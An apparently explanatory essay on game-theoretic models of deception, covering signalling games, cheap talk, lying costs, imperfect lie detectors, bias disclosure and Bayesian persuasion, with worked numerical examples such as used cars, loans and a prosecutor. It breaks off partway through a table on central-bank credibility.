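# How an observer's prior beliefs about an agent's type limit or widen the agent's power to mislead

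## Types, priors and what counts as misleading

Game theorists treat deception as a problem of inference between two parties. A *sender*, such as a car dealer, a stock analyst or a general moving troops, knows something and sends a message or takes an action. A *receiver* observes it and then makes a decision that matters to both. How far the sender can mislead the receiver depends on both the message and what the receiver already believed about the kind of sender it faces. A suspicious buyer may reject a claim that a trusting one would believe. Economists began to model such situations in the 1970s to explain why firms offer warranties and workers get degrees. Later theories of cheap talk, persuasion and reputation use the same basic elements.

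### The game and the update

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) sets out the standard signalling game. The sender has private information. The receiver has a probability for each thing that information could be, and both sides know those probabilities. The sender picks a signal, the receiver sees it and acts, and the payoffs can depend on the information, the signal and the action. In the paper's running example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is a sound "peach" or a faulty "lemon", but the buyer does not.

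Kreps and Sobel use "type" for everything the sender privately knows. For questions about deception, it helps to split that knowledge in two. The *state* is the fact at issue, here the quality of the car. The *type* is the sender's private goals or fixed way of behaving. An *honest* type always reports truthfully. An *opportunistic* type tells the truth or lies, whichever serves its goals, and a hostile sender is an opportunist whose goals directly oppose the receiver's. The honest type is an example of a *commitment type*, which follows a fixed rule whatever the incentives.

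The probabilities that the receiver holds before any message are its *prior*, and the ones it holds afterwards are its *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(type | message) = P(message | type) × P(type) ÷ P(message)

The same rule applies to states. Suppose that 40 of every 100 used cars are sound ("peaches"), that 80 of every 100 sellers are honest whichever car they own, and that the other 20 are opportunists who always say "peach". Then 52 of every 100 buyers hear "peach", 32 from honest owners of peaches and 20 from opportunists, 8 of whom happen to own a peach. Since 40 of those 52 cars are peaches, a buyer who hears the word should raise the probability that the car is a peach from 40% to 77%. The buyer should also lower the probability that the seller is honest from 80% to 62%, because only 32 of the 52 sellers who say "peach" are honest. A buyer who hears "lemon" learns that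 the car is a lemon and that the seller is honest. When the two parties meet repeatedly, the sender's *reputation* is the receiver's current posterior probability that the sender is a given commitment type.

### What a signal can reveal

An *equilibrium* of such a game is a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given the other's strategy, and the receiver's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Kreps and Sobel distinguish equilibria by how much the signal reveals about the sender's type.

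- In a *separating* equilibrium, senders with different information send different signals, so the signal reveals everything. A long warranty can do this for cars, because it costs the owner of a peach little and the owner of a lemon a lot.
- In a *pooling* equilibrium everyone sends the same signal, and the receiver is left with its prior.
- In a partly pooling equilibrium the signals overlap. The receiver learns something, but a good signal may still come from a bad source. The market with 80 honest sellers is a case of this.

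Bayes' rule does not determine what a receiver should believe after a signal that no one was expected to send, because the signal's probability is zero and the formula would divide by it. The receiver could therefore interpret the signal in many ways, and the interpretation senders expect affects what they do. If buyers would take any unusual warranty as proof of a lemon, no seller will offer one, so the buyers' belief is never tested. This is one reason signalling games tend to have many equilibria.

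Warranties work because they cost different sellers different amounts. *Cheap talk*, by contrast, is communication that costs nothing, binds no one, and cannot be verified by a third party. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the talk and the sender has no reason to make it informative. Talk can still inform when the two sides' interests partly coincide, though only coarsely. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, suppose the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's action to be 0.05 higher than the receiver does. In equilibrium, the sender can then convey at most three distinguishable messages, however rich the language. Cheap talk can also inform because the sender might be honest, as in the car example.

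### Lying and deceiving

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement that the sender believes to be false. To identify one, an outsider needs to know what the words mean and what the sender knows, but not how the message affects the audience's beliefs. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

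"Further from the truth" has an exact meaning here. Write b(m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. In a given state, m is deceptive if there is some other message n, after which the receiver would give the true state a positive probability, such that

b(m) = p × b(n) + (1 − p) × r

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and r is a set of beliefs that rules the true state out. The beliefs after m are the beliefs after n, watered down with something false. Take the opportunist with a lemon who says "peach". The buyer now gives "lemon" a probability of 23%, where the word "lemon" would have produced 100%. The statement is a lie and it also deceives.

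The test for deception compares a message's effect with what the sender could have brought about, and gives the receiver's prior no special role. Telling half the truth can therefore count as deception even when it leaves the receiver better informed than before, if the sender could have told the whole truth and been believed. A perfectly rational receiver can also be deceived. Sobel points out that such a receiver is right on average and knows that some messages will mislead it, yet may still prefer listening to learning nothing.

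Lies that do not deceive are common. If every referee inflates letters of recommendation and every employer discounts them by the right amount, the letters are false but the employers' beliefs are accurate. *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, reports a similar result from an experiment. A sender promised a receiver some share of $10, and if the receiver agreed to play, the sender then divided the money however they liked. When two senders competed for one receiver, the average promise over all laboratory rounds rose from $4.90 to $5.90, but neither the amounts senders handed over nor the amounts receivers expected rose significantly. Some senders in both versions still deceived receivers by promising a fair share and giving nothing, but the extra dollar promised under competition seems to have fooled few people. With a single sender, a promise of $6 was rare and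 usually a bad sign, since more than half of such promises ended in a payment of zero. Under competition fewer than a fifth did, and a $6 promise signalled roughly what a $5 promise had signalled with a single sender.

Deception without lying is the more troubling case for anyone who checks statements one at a time. In a model that Sobel first published in 1985, a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's tells the truth for a while. Each of these early statements is accurate about the state but misleads the receiver about the sender's type, because it makes the receiver more confident that the two share interests. The sender later exploits that confidence.

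Some speakers distinguish between saying something false and leaving someone with a false belief. In *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025) designed a laboratory game in which a sender sometimes has to say something false to leave the receiver with an accurate belief. Many subjects did so, and the estimates imply that about 30% of them are averse to deceiving as such. Penalties for false statements and penalties for false beliefs also have different effects. In a model from *Truth and Deception* by Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), a sender who wants to look good, such as a manager addressing investors, must report in a language that fits the facts imperfectly. A heavier penalty for departing from the literally correct report reduces exaggeration, but it also makes the report less informative, because the manager passes on the quirks of the language along with the facts. A heavier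 penalty for distorting investors' beliefs increases exaggeration, but investors can predict the exaggeration and subtract it, which leaves them with more precise information.

### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

A receiver in a signalling game relies on three beliefs. The first is a prior over states, such as that 40% of cars are peaches. The second is a prior over types, such as that 80% of sellers are honest. The third is a belief about how each type behaves, such as that honest sellers report the truth and opportunists always say "peach". The receiver needs all three to apply Bayes' rule, and an error in any of them can make its conclusion wrong. The promises experiment is most naturally read as a change in the third belief, because receivers had no particular reason to think that competing senders were better or worse people, but they interpreted the same words differently.

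A sender can exploit a receiver's mistake about how a type behaves even when the receiver's prior over types is correct. Sobel describes a two-round game, due to David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel, in which half of first players are simple and always play Up, and the other half are strategic. The second player knows this split but lumps the two rounds together, and so assumes that strategic players choose Up half the time in each. In fact they always play Up first and Down second. After seeing Up, the second player calculates 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) and concludes that the opponent is simple with probability two thirds. The correct probability is still one half, because both types always open with Up. The second player then prepares for another Up, and a strategic opponent plays Down and wins the larger prize, having misled the second player without making any statement.

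### Confident of what?

A *confident* prior puts nearly all its weight on one type, and a *diffuse* prior spreads its weight over several. A receiver with a confident prior learns little about the sender's type from one message. In the car market, a buyer who was 95% sure of the seller's honesty is still 88% sure after hearing "peach", and one who was 5% sure drops to 2%. A buyer with a diffuse prior of 50% drops to 29%.

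These two confident buyers are equally hard to teach, but a dishonest seller can mislead one far more easily than the other. The buyer who is confident of honesty takes the word "peach" almost at face value, so a lie misleads this buyer almost as much as any lie could. The buyer who is confident of opportunism treats the word as noise. Sobel's formal result for the limiting case is that no message can deceive a receiver whose beliefs are the same after every message. The distrust that protects the second buyer from lies also prevents honest sellers from informing that buyer.

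A receiver who thinks the sender is hostile may believe the opposite of each message instead of ignoring it, and a sender who expects this can mislead the receiver by telling the truth. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, give the example of a dealer who makes more money on the cheap car and so tells the customer, truthfully, that it is a lemon, hoping the customer will take the warning for a sales trick. They tested for this tactic with 593 senders, who each told a receiver which of two options paid the receiver more. They asked the senders whether they expected the receiver to follow the message, and also had them play a version in which the message alone determined the outcome. Forty-one senders (6.9%) told the truth while expecting disbelief, then lied in the version where the lie was certain to work. A further 9.4% made the same choices but said they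 expected to be trusted, and the researchers suspect most of them of hiding the same plan. About 87% of receivers followed the message, so most truths told in the hope of disbelief would have helped the receiver.

### Room to mislead and expected harm

Two quantities measure how exposed a receiver is. *Room to mislead* is how often, or how profitably, an opportunistic sender can cause a mistaken decision, given the receiver's prior. *Expected harm* is the probability of a mistaken decision, averaged over the sender's possible types.

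The car market shows how they can differ. Suppose the buyer can either buy at a fixed price or walk away, and buying a lemon is as bad as passing up a peach. The buyer then buys whenever a peach is more likely than not. Opportunists still say "peach" every time, and the buyer's prior that a seller is honest matches the actual share of honest sellers.

| Share of honest sellers | Probability of a peach after hearing "peach" | Buyer's response to "peach" | Lemons an opportunist can sell | Mistaken decisions overall |
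|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | Walks away | None | 40% |
| 50% | 57% | Buys | All | 30% |
| 80% | 77% | Buys | All | 12% |
| 95% | 93% | Buys | All | 3% |

When 20% of sellers are honest, an opportunist can achieve nothing, but the buyer is wrong more often than in any other row because every peach goes unsold. Once the honest share passes one third, the buyer starts to trust the seller's word, so room to mislead jumps from nothing to its maximum, while expected harm begins to fall. When prices adjust, the two still move in opposite directions, but more smoothly. If competing buyers bid what they think the car is worth, and a peach is worth $10,000 and a lemon nothing, an opportunist gets $7,692 for a lemon when 80% of sellers are honest and $9,302 when 95% are, so each lie earns more as liars become rarer. Sobel notes a related effect in John Morgan and Phillip Stocken's model of stock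 recommendations, where some analysts share the investor's interests and others want the price to go up. This mix leaves more opportunity to deceive than if all the analysts were biased.

These figures assume that the buyer's prior is correct. A buyer who is 95% sure of honesty, in a market where only half of sellers are honest, will buy a lemon 30% of the time while expecting to do so 3% of the time. The opposite error is worse in this example. A buyer who thinks only 20% of sellers are honest, when 95% of them are, rejects every car and is wrong 40% of the time. Believing the seller would have been wrong 3% of the time.

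## One message from a sender who may be honest

In the car market, a small rise in the share of honest sellers could lead an opportunist to switch from selling no lemons to selling all of them. A simpler example shows exactly where that jump occurs. A receiver must accept or reject a single case, such as a loan application, which is good with probability 0.3. The receiver gains 1 by accepting a good case, loses 1 by accepting a bad one, and gets 0 by rejecting. A sender who knows whether the case is good or bad reports "good" or "bad". The sender is honest with probability h and otherwise is an opportunist who wants the case accepted whether it is good or bad.

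### The point where trust begins

An opportunist gains nothing by saying "bad", so suppose that opportunists always say "good". The receiver then hears "good" whenever the case is good (probability 0.3) and whenever an opportunist has a bad case (probability 0.7 × (1 − h)). By Bayes' rule,

P(good case | "good") = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − h))

Accepting is worthwhile if this is at least one half, which requires 0.7 × (1 − h) to be at most 0.3, so the threshold is h = 4/7, or about 57%. For the table, we assume that a receiver exactly at the threshold accepts, and that h is both the true share of honest senders and the receiver's prior.

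| h | Probability of a good case after "good" | Response to "good" | Bad cases accepted (share of all cases) | Good cases rejected (share of all cases) | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 42% | Rejects | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 4/7 | 50% | Accepts | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 81% | Accepts | 7% | 0% | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 98% | Accepts | 0.7% | 0% | 0.293 |

Below the threshold, a liar cannot mislead the receiver. If the receiver accepted "good" even occasionally, every opportunist with a bad case would say it, and accepting would lose money on average. The receiver therefore rejects every case, including the 30% that are good.

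At the threshold, false acceptances jump from zero to their peak of 30%. The total number of mistakes does not change, because they replace an equal number of false rejections, so the receiver does no better than someone who ignores the message. Above the threshold, expected harm is 0.7 × (1 − h), which falls steadily as honest senders become more common. As in the car market, though, any opportunist with a bad case still gets it accepted.

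The threshold for h depends on the stakes and on the prior over states. If the receiver lost 10 instead of 1 by accepting a bad case, it would need h to be at least 96%, and false acceptances would peak at 3% of cases instead of 30%. If at least half of all cases were good, the receiver would accept without any report, so an opportunist would not need to be believed.

The word "good" carries information here only because some senders are honest whatever they stand to gain. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that costless messages carry no information in a model where every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. It also finds that messages become partly informative if their cost differs between types, even by an arbitrarily small amount.

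### When lying costs something

Suppose that an opportunist gains 1 from acceptance and loses c, somewhere between 0 and 1, by calling a bad case good. Above the threshold this loss changes nothing, because acceptance is certain and the gain of 1 exceeds c.

Below the threshold, rejecting everything is no longer an equilibrium. If the receiver did so, no opportunist would bear the cost of lying, every "good" report would be true, and the receiver should start accepting. If the receiver always accepted, every opportunist would lie again. In equilibrium, opportunists lie just often enough that a "good" report is equally likely to be true or false, and the receiver accepts it with probability c, which makes the expected gain from a lie equal to its cost. With h = 0.4 and c = 0.2, opportunists lie in about 71% of their bad cases and the receiver accepts one "good" report in five. Bad acceptances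 are then 6% of all cases and rejected good cases 24%, so mistakes still total 30%. The cost lets some lies succeed without reducing the receiver's mistakes. It protects the receiver only once it is as large as the prize.

Many lies are exaggerations, which can be large or small. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studied a sender who knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher than it is. The sender can claim any number in that range, but the penalty grows as the claim gets further from the truth. The penalty might come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. In equilibrium, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver marks the claims down accordingly. A sender who stopped exaggerating would do worse, because the receiver would mark down a truthful claim as well.

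Kartik derives how fast claims must rise with t for the receiver to be able to work back to the truth. Take the common quadratic version, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to be higher by b, and lying costs k times the square of the exaggeration. Kartik's condition then reduces to

ρ′(t) = b ÷ (k × (ρ(t) − t))

where ρ(t) is the number that a sender with true number t claims. The exaggeration, ρ(t) − t, starts at zero for the lowest sender and climbs toward b ÷ k, so doubling the cost halves its ceiling. But claims cannot go above 1, and since everyone is exaggerating, senders run out of claims before they run out of true numbers. Those near the top all claim to be at 1, and the receiver can separate them only roughly, if at all. When every sender's cheapest claim is the truth, no cost of lying is large enough to remove this crowding completely. Very high costs bring senders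 close to telling the truth. Very low costs produce extreme exaggeration and leave the receiver with about as much information as cheap talk would.

A sender's doubts about the receiver can have the same effect as a lying cost. Suppose the sender thinks the receiver is credulous with probability q and would then take any claim literally. A large exaggeration might raise a credulous receiver's belief higher than the sender wants. Kartik shows that this risk is equivalent to a lying cost with k = q ÷ (1 − q), so a 20% chance of credulity has the same effect as k = 0.25. The risk no longer restrains a sender who is so biased that no belief would be too high.

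Receivers can subtract an exaggeration only if they know how much the sender stands to gain. Bertomeu and Cheynel model managers who report in an imperfect language, and in an extension they assume that receivers don't know this. A heavier penalty for departing from the literal report makes reports less informative in the main model, but in the extension it can make them more informative, because it reduces the part of each report that reflects the manager's motive.

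### Paying for the false belief

In Kartik's model, a false claim lowers the sender's payoff even if nobody believes it. In Eilat and Neeman's (2023) *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, the sender is penalized only for changing what the receiver believes. The receiver expects the sender to follow some rule for choosing messages and interprets each message by that rule. A sender who breaks the rule loses α times the distance between the resulting belief and the belief the expected message would have produced.

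One of their examples is an accept-or-reject game like the one above, but with no honest type. Without a deception cost, the receiver would accept nothing. Assume the players reach the equilibrium that is best for the sender, with ties broken in the receiver's favor. Then their results, applied to cases that are good with probability 0.3, depend on α as follows.

| Deception cost α | What "good" means | Cases accepted | Bad cases accepted |
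|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True every time | 30% | 0% |
| 1.25 | True 80% of the time | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 or more | True 50% of the time | 60% | 30% |

At α = 1, telling the truth is credible. Calling a bad case good would gain the sender 1, but it would also move the receiver's belief from 0 to 1, which carries a penalty of 1. Below α = 1, the sender would gain by lying, and the receiver gains nothing from listening. Above it, a looser rule is also credible. At α = 1.25, if the receiver expects "good" to be true only 80% of the time, the message moves the belief by 0.8, and the penalty is again 1 (1.25 × 0.8). The sender therefore has no reason to break the rule, and gets more cases accepted than by always telling the truth.

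So in this example, a sender who minds deception more can leave the receiver worse off. The sender never breaks the rule, and by Eilat and Neeman's definition never deceives anyone, but the rule lets more bad cases through. An unlimited deception cost amounts to a binding promise to follow whatever rule the sender picks. But the harm depends on the sender choosing the rule. Full honesty remains credible at every α of 1 or more, so a receiver who could insist on it would make no mistakes.

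Deception costs are more clearly helpful when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer. Eilat and Neeman show that in the Crawford and Sobel model, a deception cost works like a reduction in the sender's bias. For a sender who wants the action to be 0.05 higher than the receiver does, an α of 0.08 raises the maximum number of messages from three to seven, and an α of 0.1 lets the sender credibly reveal the exact state.

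### A detector that is sometimes wrong

A receiver may also have a way to spot lies, such as a phishing filter or the ability to notice nervous behaviour. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect detector to a game with a hostile sender. The detector raises an alarm after most lies and some true messages, and the receiver sees both the message and any alarm before acting.

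In their case study, the deceiver defends a computer network and the receiver attacks it. Some machines on the network do real work, while others are *honeypots*, decoys that waste attackers' time and record their methods. The defender can make a decoy look busy or a real machine look idle. The attacker sees how active a machine appears, and a detector may also flag signs of fakery. The attacker then attacks or withdraws. The detector catches 90% of disguises and wrongly flags 30% of undisguised machines.

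Whether the attacker uses the detector depends on the prior over states, here the share of machines that are honeypots. The attacker attacks every machine when that share is below 19% and withdraws from every machine when it is above 67%, so alarms affect what the attacker does only between 19% and 67%. From 9% to 19%, the defender disguises every honeypot as a busy machine and the detector flags nine in ten of them, but honeypots are so rare that the attacker does better to ignore the alarms.

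A deceiver can benefit from an accurate detector. Suppose 10% of machines are honeypots, or decoys. An attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every machine. This is the worst outcome for the defender, because losing a real machine does much more harm than having an attacker avoid a decoy. With a good enough detector, the attacker acts on the evidence and sometimes leaves real machines alone. But when 40% of machines are honeypots, the defender does best against the least accurate of the three detectors that Pawlick and colleagues compared.

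A similar reversal occurs in the loan example if the receiver gets a detector with the same error rates. A "good" that raises no alarm is now worth accepting no matter how few senders are honest, because it is true at least 75% of the time. A "good" that raises an alarm is worth accepting only if h is at least 6/7, or about 86%.

| h | Liar's success rate without the detector | Liar's success rate with it | Mistaken decisions without it | Mistaken decisions with it |
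|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 13.2% |
| 4/7 | 100% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

For the suspicious receiver in the top row, the detector more than halves the number of mistakes. It also gives liars a 10% chance of being believed, where they had none before, because the receiver now accepts messages that don't set off the alarm. The trusting receivers in the bottom two rows get no benefit. At h = 0.9, a "good" message that sets off the alarm is still true 59% of the time, so the receiver accepts it. For an alarm to change that receiver's mind, the detector would have to flag fewer than 21% of true messages while still catching 90% of lies. This limit falls as the receiver's trust rises, to about 2% at h = 0.99.

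The kind of error a detector makes also affects how often a hostile sender tells the truth. Pawlick and colleagues' formulas imply that, when the two possible mistakes are equally harmful and neither state is much likelier than the other, the sender tells the truth three times in four if the detector catches 90% of lies and flags 30% of truths, but only one time in four if it catches 70% of lies and flags 10% of truths. In their numerical comparisons, the receiver does equally well with either kind of detector, so counting true statements would be a poor way to judge how well a detector protects the receiver.

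*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) finds that a sender who commits to a reporting rule in advance may also respond to better detection by lying more. When detection is weak, the extra lies cancel its effect and neither side's payoff changes. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection*, checking a claim costs the receiver money, and in the receiver's best equilibrium, the receiver inspects only the boldest claims. When the state is highest, the sender makes precise, true claims. When it is lowest, the sender makes the same claims falsely, so the receiver inspects them at random. When it is in the middle, the sender makes a vague claim that the receiver never checks.

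A sender's choice to lie depends on how detectable the lie seems, which people can misjudge. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More*, had laboratory subjects record true and false video messages about news events. The subjects expected their true messages to be more believable than they were. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade, even if they were paid to lie, but most lied for the money when persuasion was not their task. Their overconfidence in the persuasiveness of the truth protected receivers, an effect that a model with well-informed opportunists would not capture.

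### Not knowing which way the sender leans

In the loan example every opportunist wants acceptance, so the receiver can safely believe "bad" and needs to doubt only "good". Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, find a similar asymmetry when investors are unsure of an analyst's incentives. Under certain conditions, analysts who share the investors' interests can credibly convey bad news about a stock, but never good news. This is because an analyst who wants to push the price up would gladly imitate a favourable report but has no reason to imitate an unfavourable one. Any uncertainty about incentives prevents full disclosure, and there are equilibria in which analysts report only broad categories like those brokerages use.

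If a dishonest sender might want either acceptance or rejection, the receiver can't fully trust "good" or "bad". Suppose that 60% of senders in the loan example are honest. If the other 40% all want acceptance, "good" is true 52% of the time, "bad" is always true, and the receiver is wrong in 28% of cases. If half of that 40% want rejection instead and always say "bad", "good" is true 63% of the time, "bad" is true 90% of the time, and the receiver is wrong in 20% of cases. The receiver does better partly because 70% of cases are bad, so a sender who always says "bad" is right that often by accident.

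Knowing which way each sender leans can leave a receiver worse off, because strategic senders change what they say when their bias is known. If senders never changed what they said, the receiver could use this knowledge to ignore the opportunists and believe everyone else. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares advice from an expert who must reveal a bias with advice from one who need not. In many of the situations it studies, both parties could do better without disclosure. Hiding the bias lets a more biased expert communicate more precisely, and if experts may lean in different directions, it can do the same for a less biased one.

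In the model of *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), where the expert may not know the state, disclosing the expert's bias hurts the decision-maker only if the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to be informed. In other cases the decision-maker benefits, so the harm is not a general case for secrecy. When disclosure does hurt, it hurts more if the decision-maker was more uncertain about the bias beforehand. Experts in this model prefer to keep their bias private, so a decision-maker cannot count on them to volunteer it.

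Receivers adjust when they know which way a sender is biased. Chung and Harbaugh ran an experiment in which an expert recommends one of two actions and the decision-maker can also choose neither, like a customer who leaves a shop without buying. When decision-makers knew that the expert was biased toward one action, they partly discounted recommendations for it and more often chose neither.

A sender with verifiable evidence can mislead by staying silent. If the receiver doesn't know the sender's bias, silence is hard to interpret, because the sender might be hiding good news or bad. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) considers such senders when the receiver will also get information from elsewhere. A sender who is undecided about disclosing expects that, after a silence, this outside information will move the receiver's estimate in the direction the sender wants, whether that is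 up or down.

A second opinion may also help a receiver who doubts the sender. In the loan example with h = 0.4, a single "good" raises the probability of a good case only from 30% to 42%, so the receiver rejects. If two independent senders of this kind both say "good", the probability is 54% and the receiver should accept. Glazer, Herrera and Perry reach a related conclusion in *Fake Persuasion* about product reviews, some honest and the rest fabricated. Fake reviewers can shift the public's beliefs in the direction they want, but information still accumulates as long as some reviews are honest.

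Both results rely on senders who stay honest whatever anyone else does. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) has no such senders. Each of two partially informed experts is either moderately or extremely biased, and only that expert knows which. If the decision-maker is worried enough about extreme bias, consulting one expert can be better than consulting two.

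## Persuasion when the sender designs the evidence

In the loan example, an opportunist could not mislead a receiver who was sure of facing one, because the receiver ignored everything it said. A self-interested sender can still persuade such a receiver by offering evidence instead of assurances. If the receiver can see which test the sender chose, and the sender cannot change or hide the result, the receiver has reason to take the result seriously, even knowing that the sender picked the test for its own benefit. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a sender can achieve this way.

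### The prosecutor's investigation

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

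With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is therefore guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions, but still has no better way to respond to the evidence.

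The loan example gives the same figures only when the receiver's trust is exactly at the threshold of 4/7, whereas here the sender chooses the error rate.

### The ceiling on acceptance

Bayes' rule requires the receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, to average to its prior. The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge at 50% in 60 cases out of 100 and at 0% in the other 40, for an average of 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction on what a test can do, so for any set of posteriors with the right average, some test produces it.

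The highest possible rate of acceptance follows directly. Let p be the prior probability of the state in which the receiver wants to accept (here, guilt), and let t be the lowest posterior at which it accepts. Suppose a test leads to acceptance with probability q. The receiver's posterior averages at least t in those cases and at least 0 in the rest, so

p ≥ q × t + (1 − q) × 0, and therefore q ≤ p ÷ t

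To reach this ceiling, the sender needs a test that leaves the receiver's belief at exactly t when a case passes and at exactly 0 when it fails. The test must pass every good case and a share p(1 − t) ÷ (t(1 − p)) of the bad ones. For the prosecutor, the ceiling is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%, and the test passes 3/7 of the bad cases.

Mistaken acceptances make up p/t − p of all cases. A stricter receiver makes far fewer of them. When p is 0.3, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts them from 30% of cases to about 3%. A higher prior makes them more common until p reaches t. With t at 0.5, they rise from 10% of cases when p is 0.1 to nearly 50% when p is just under 0.5, so the sender can mislead most often when the receiver is already close to accepting. Once p passes t, the receiver accepts without any evidence, the sender provides none, and mistakes fall as good cases become more common.

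A judge who updates perfectly still gets 30% of verdicts wrong. Correct updating ensures that half of the defendants to whom the judge assigns a 50% chance of guilt are guilty, but not that the judge's beliefs end up close to 0 or 1. The prosecutor wants as many defendants as possible to have exactly the probability of guilt at which the judge will convict. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because per 100 defendants it replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. Yet nobody has lied, and nobody has deceived the judge in Sobel's sense either, since the prosecutor has no other message to send once the result is in.

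### The best test for any payoff

When there are more than two actions, the p/t formula no longer applies, but a graph can give the answer. Let v(a) be the sender's payoff when the receiver believes that the state is good with probability a. With two states, the most that a sender can get from a receiver with prior p is

V(p) = the maximum of w × v(a) + (1 − w) × v(b), where w × a + (1 − w) × b = p

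A straight line joining two points on the graph of v, at beliefs a and b, represents a test that leaves the receiver at a with probability w and at b otherwise. The best test corresponds to the line that is highest at p. Economists call finding this line *concavification*, because plotting its height for every p produces the lowest concave curve that never falls below v. In the prosecutor's case, v is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. The highest line runs from the origin to the top of the step, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

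The sender does best to reveal nothing if v is concave, because no line joining two points on the curve rises above it, and to reveal everything if v is convex. The prosecutor's step function is neither, so the best investigation reveals some innocent defendants and gives the others the same result as the guilty.

At exactly 50%, the judge is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that the judge then convicts. This assumption is usually harmless, because the prosecutor could implicate slightly fewer innocent people and make the judge strictly prefer to convict, while losing almost nothing. But Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example where it matters. The probability of guilt is 25%. The judge considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equally just for the guilty, but the prosecutor prefers an acquittal to an execution. If the judge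 always chooses prison when convicting, the usual test gives the prosecutor a payoff of 0.5. If the judge always chooses death, the same test gives −0.5, and the prosecutor should provide no evidence. The prosecutor can't fix this by changing the test, because no amount of evidence can make the judge strictly prefer prison to death.

### A report that the sender may alter

Real institutions cannot always keep their promises about evidence, and *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this problem. The sender announces a reporting rule, and the report follows it with probability χ, the sender's *credibility*. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver knows χ but cannot tell an altered report from a genuine one. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion when χ = 1 and to cheap talk when χ = 0.

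Credibility works like a prior over types, in which the receiver assigns probability χ to a commitment type and the rest to an opportunist. Unlike the honest type, the commitment type follows a rule that the sender chose, which changes the value of the receiver's trust.

Suppose a prosecutor's office might tamper with the results of an investigation. As long as χ is at least 4/7, the prosecutor can still obtain 60 convictions per 100 defendants by announcing a more accurate investigation. At χ = 0.8, the announced investigation implicates two in seven innocent defendants, and tampering raises the total to three in seven. Below 4/7, even a perfectly accurate investigation cannot offset the tampering, so the judge acquits everyone. More trust above the threshold reduced mistakes in the loan example, but here mistakes remain at 30% of cases from χ = 4/7 to χ = 1 because the prosecutor responds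 to each gain in trust by choosing a less accurate investigation.

A receiver can even do better when its trust is lower. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The leader asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none.

| Investment | Firm's profit in a good economy | Firm's profit in a bad economy |
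|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| None (0) | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the firm makes a large investment if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small one if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none if it is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the firm is indifferent between investing and not investing, and the example assumes that it invests. With no report, the firm makes a small investment and expects a profit of 1/4.

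At full credibility, the leader's best report is right three times in four. "Good" raises the firm's belief to 3/4 and leads to a large investment, while "bad" lowers it only to 1/4, so the firm still makes a small one. Each report occurs half the time, so investment averages 3/2. The firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

Now let credibility fall to 2/3. If the leader ordered the same report and always changed the result to "good" when able to, hearing "good" would raise the firm's belief only to 5/8, too low for a large investment. The leader does better to order a fully accurate report. The firm hears "good" in every good economy and in a third of bad ones, so hearing "good" raises its belief to exactly 3/4. It makes a large investment two thirds of the time and none otherwise, so investment averages 4/3. Its expected profit rises to 1/3 because it now hears "bad"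 only when the economy is bad.

| Credibility χ | Average investment | Firm's expected profit | Chance that the firm invests in a bad economy (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 30% |
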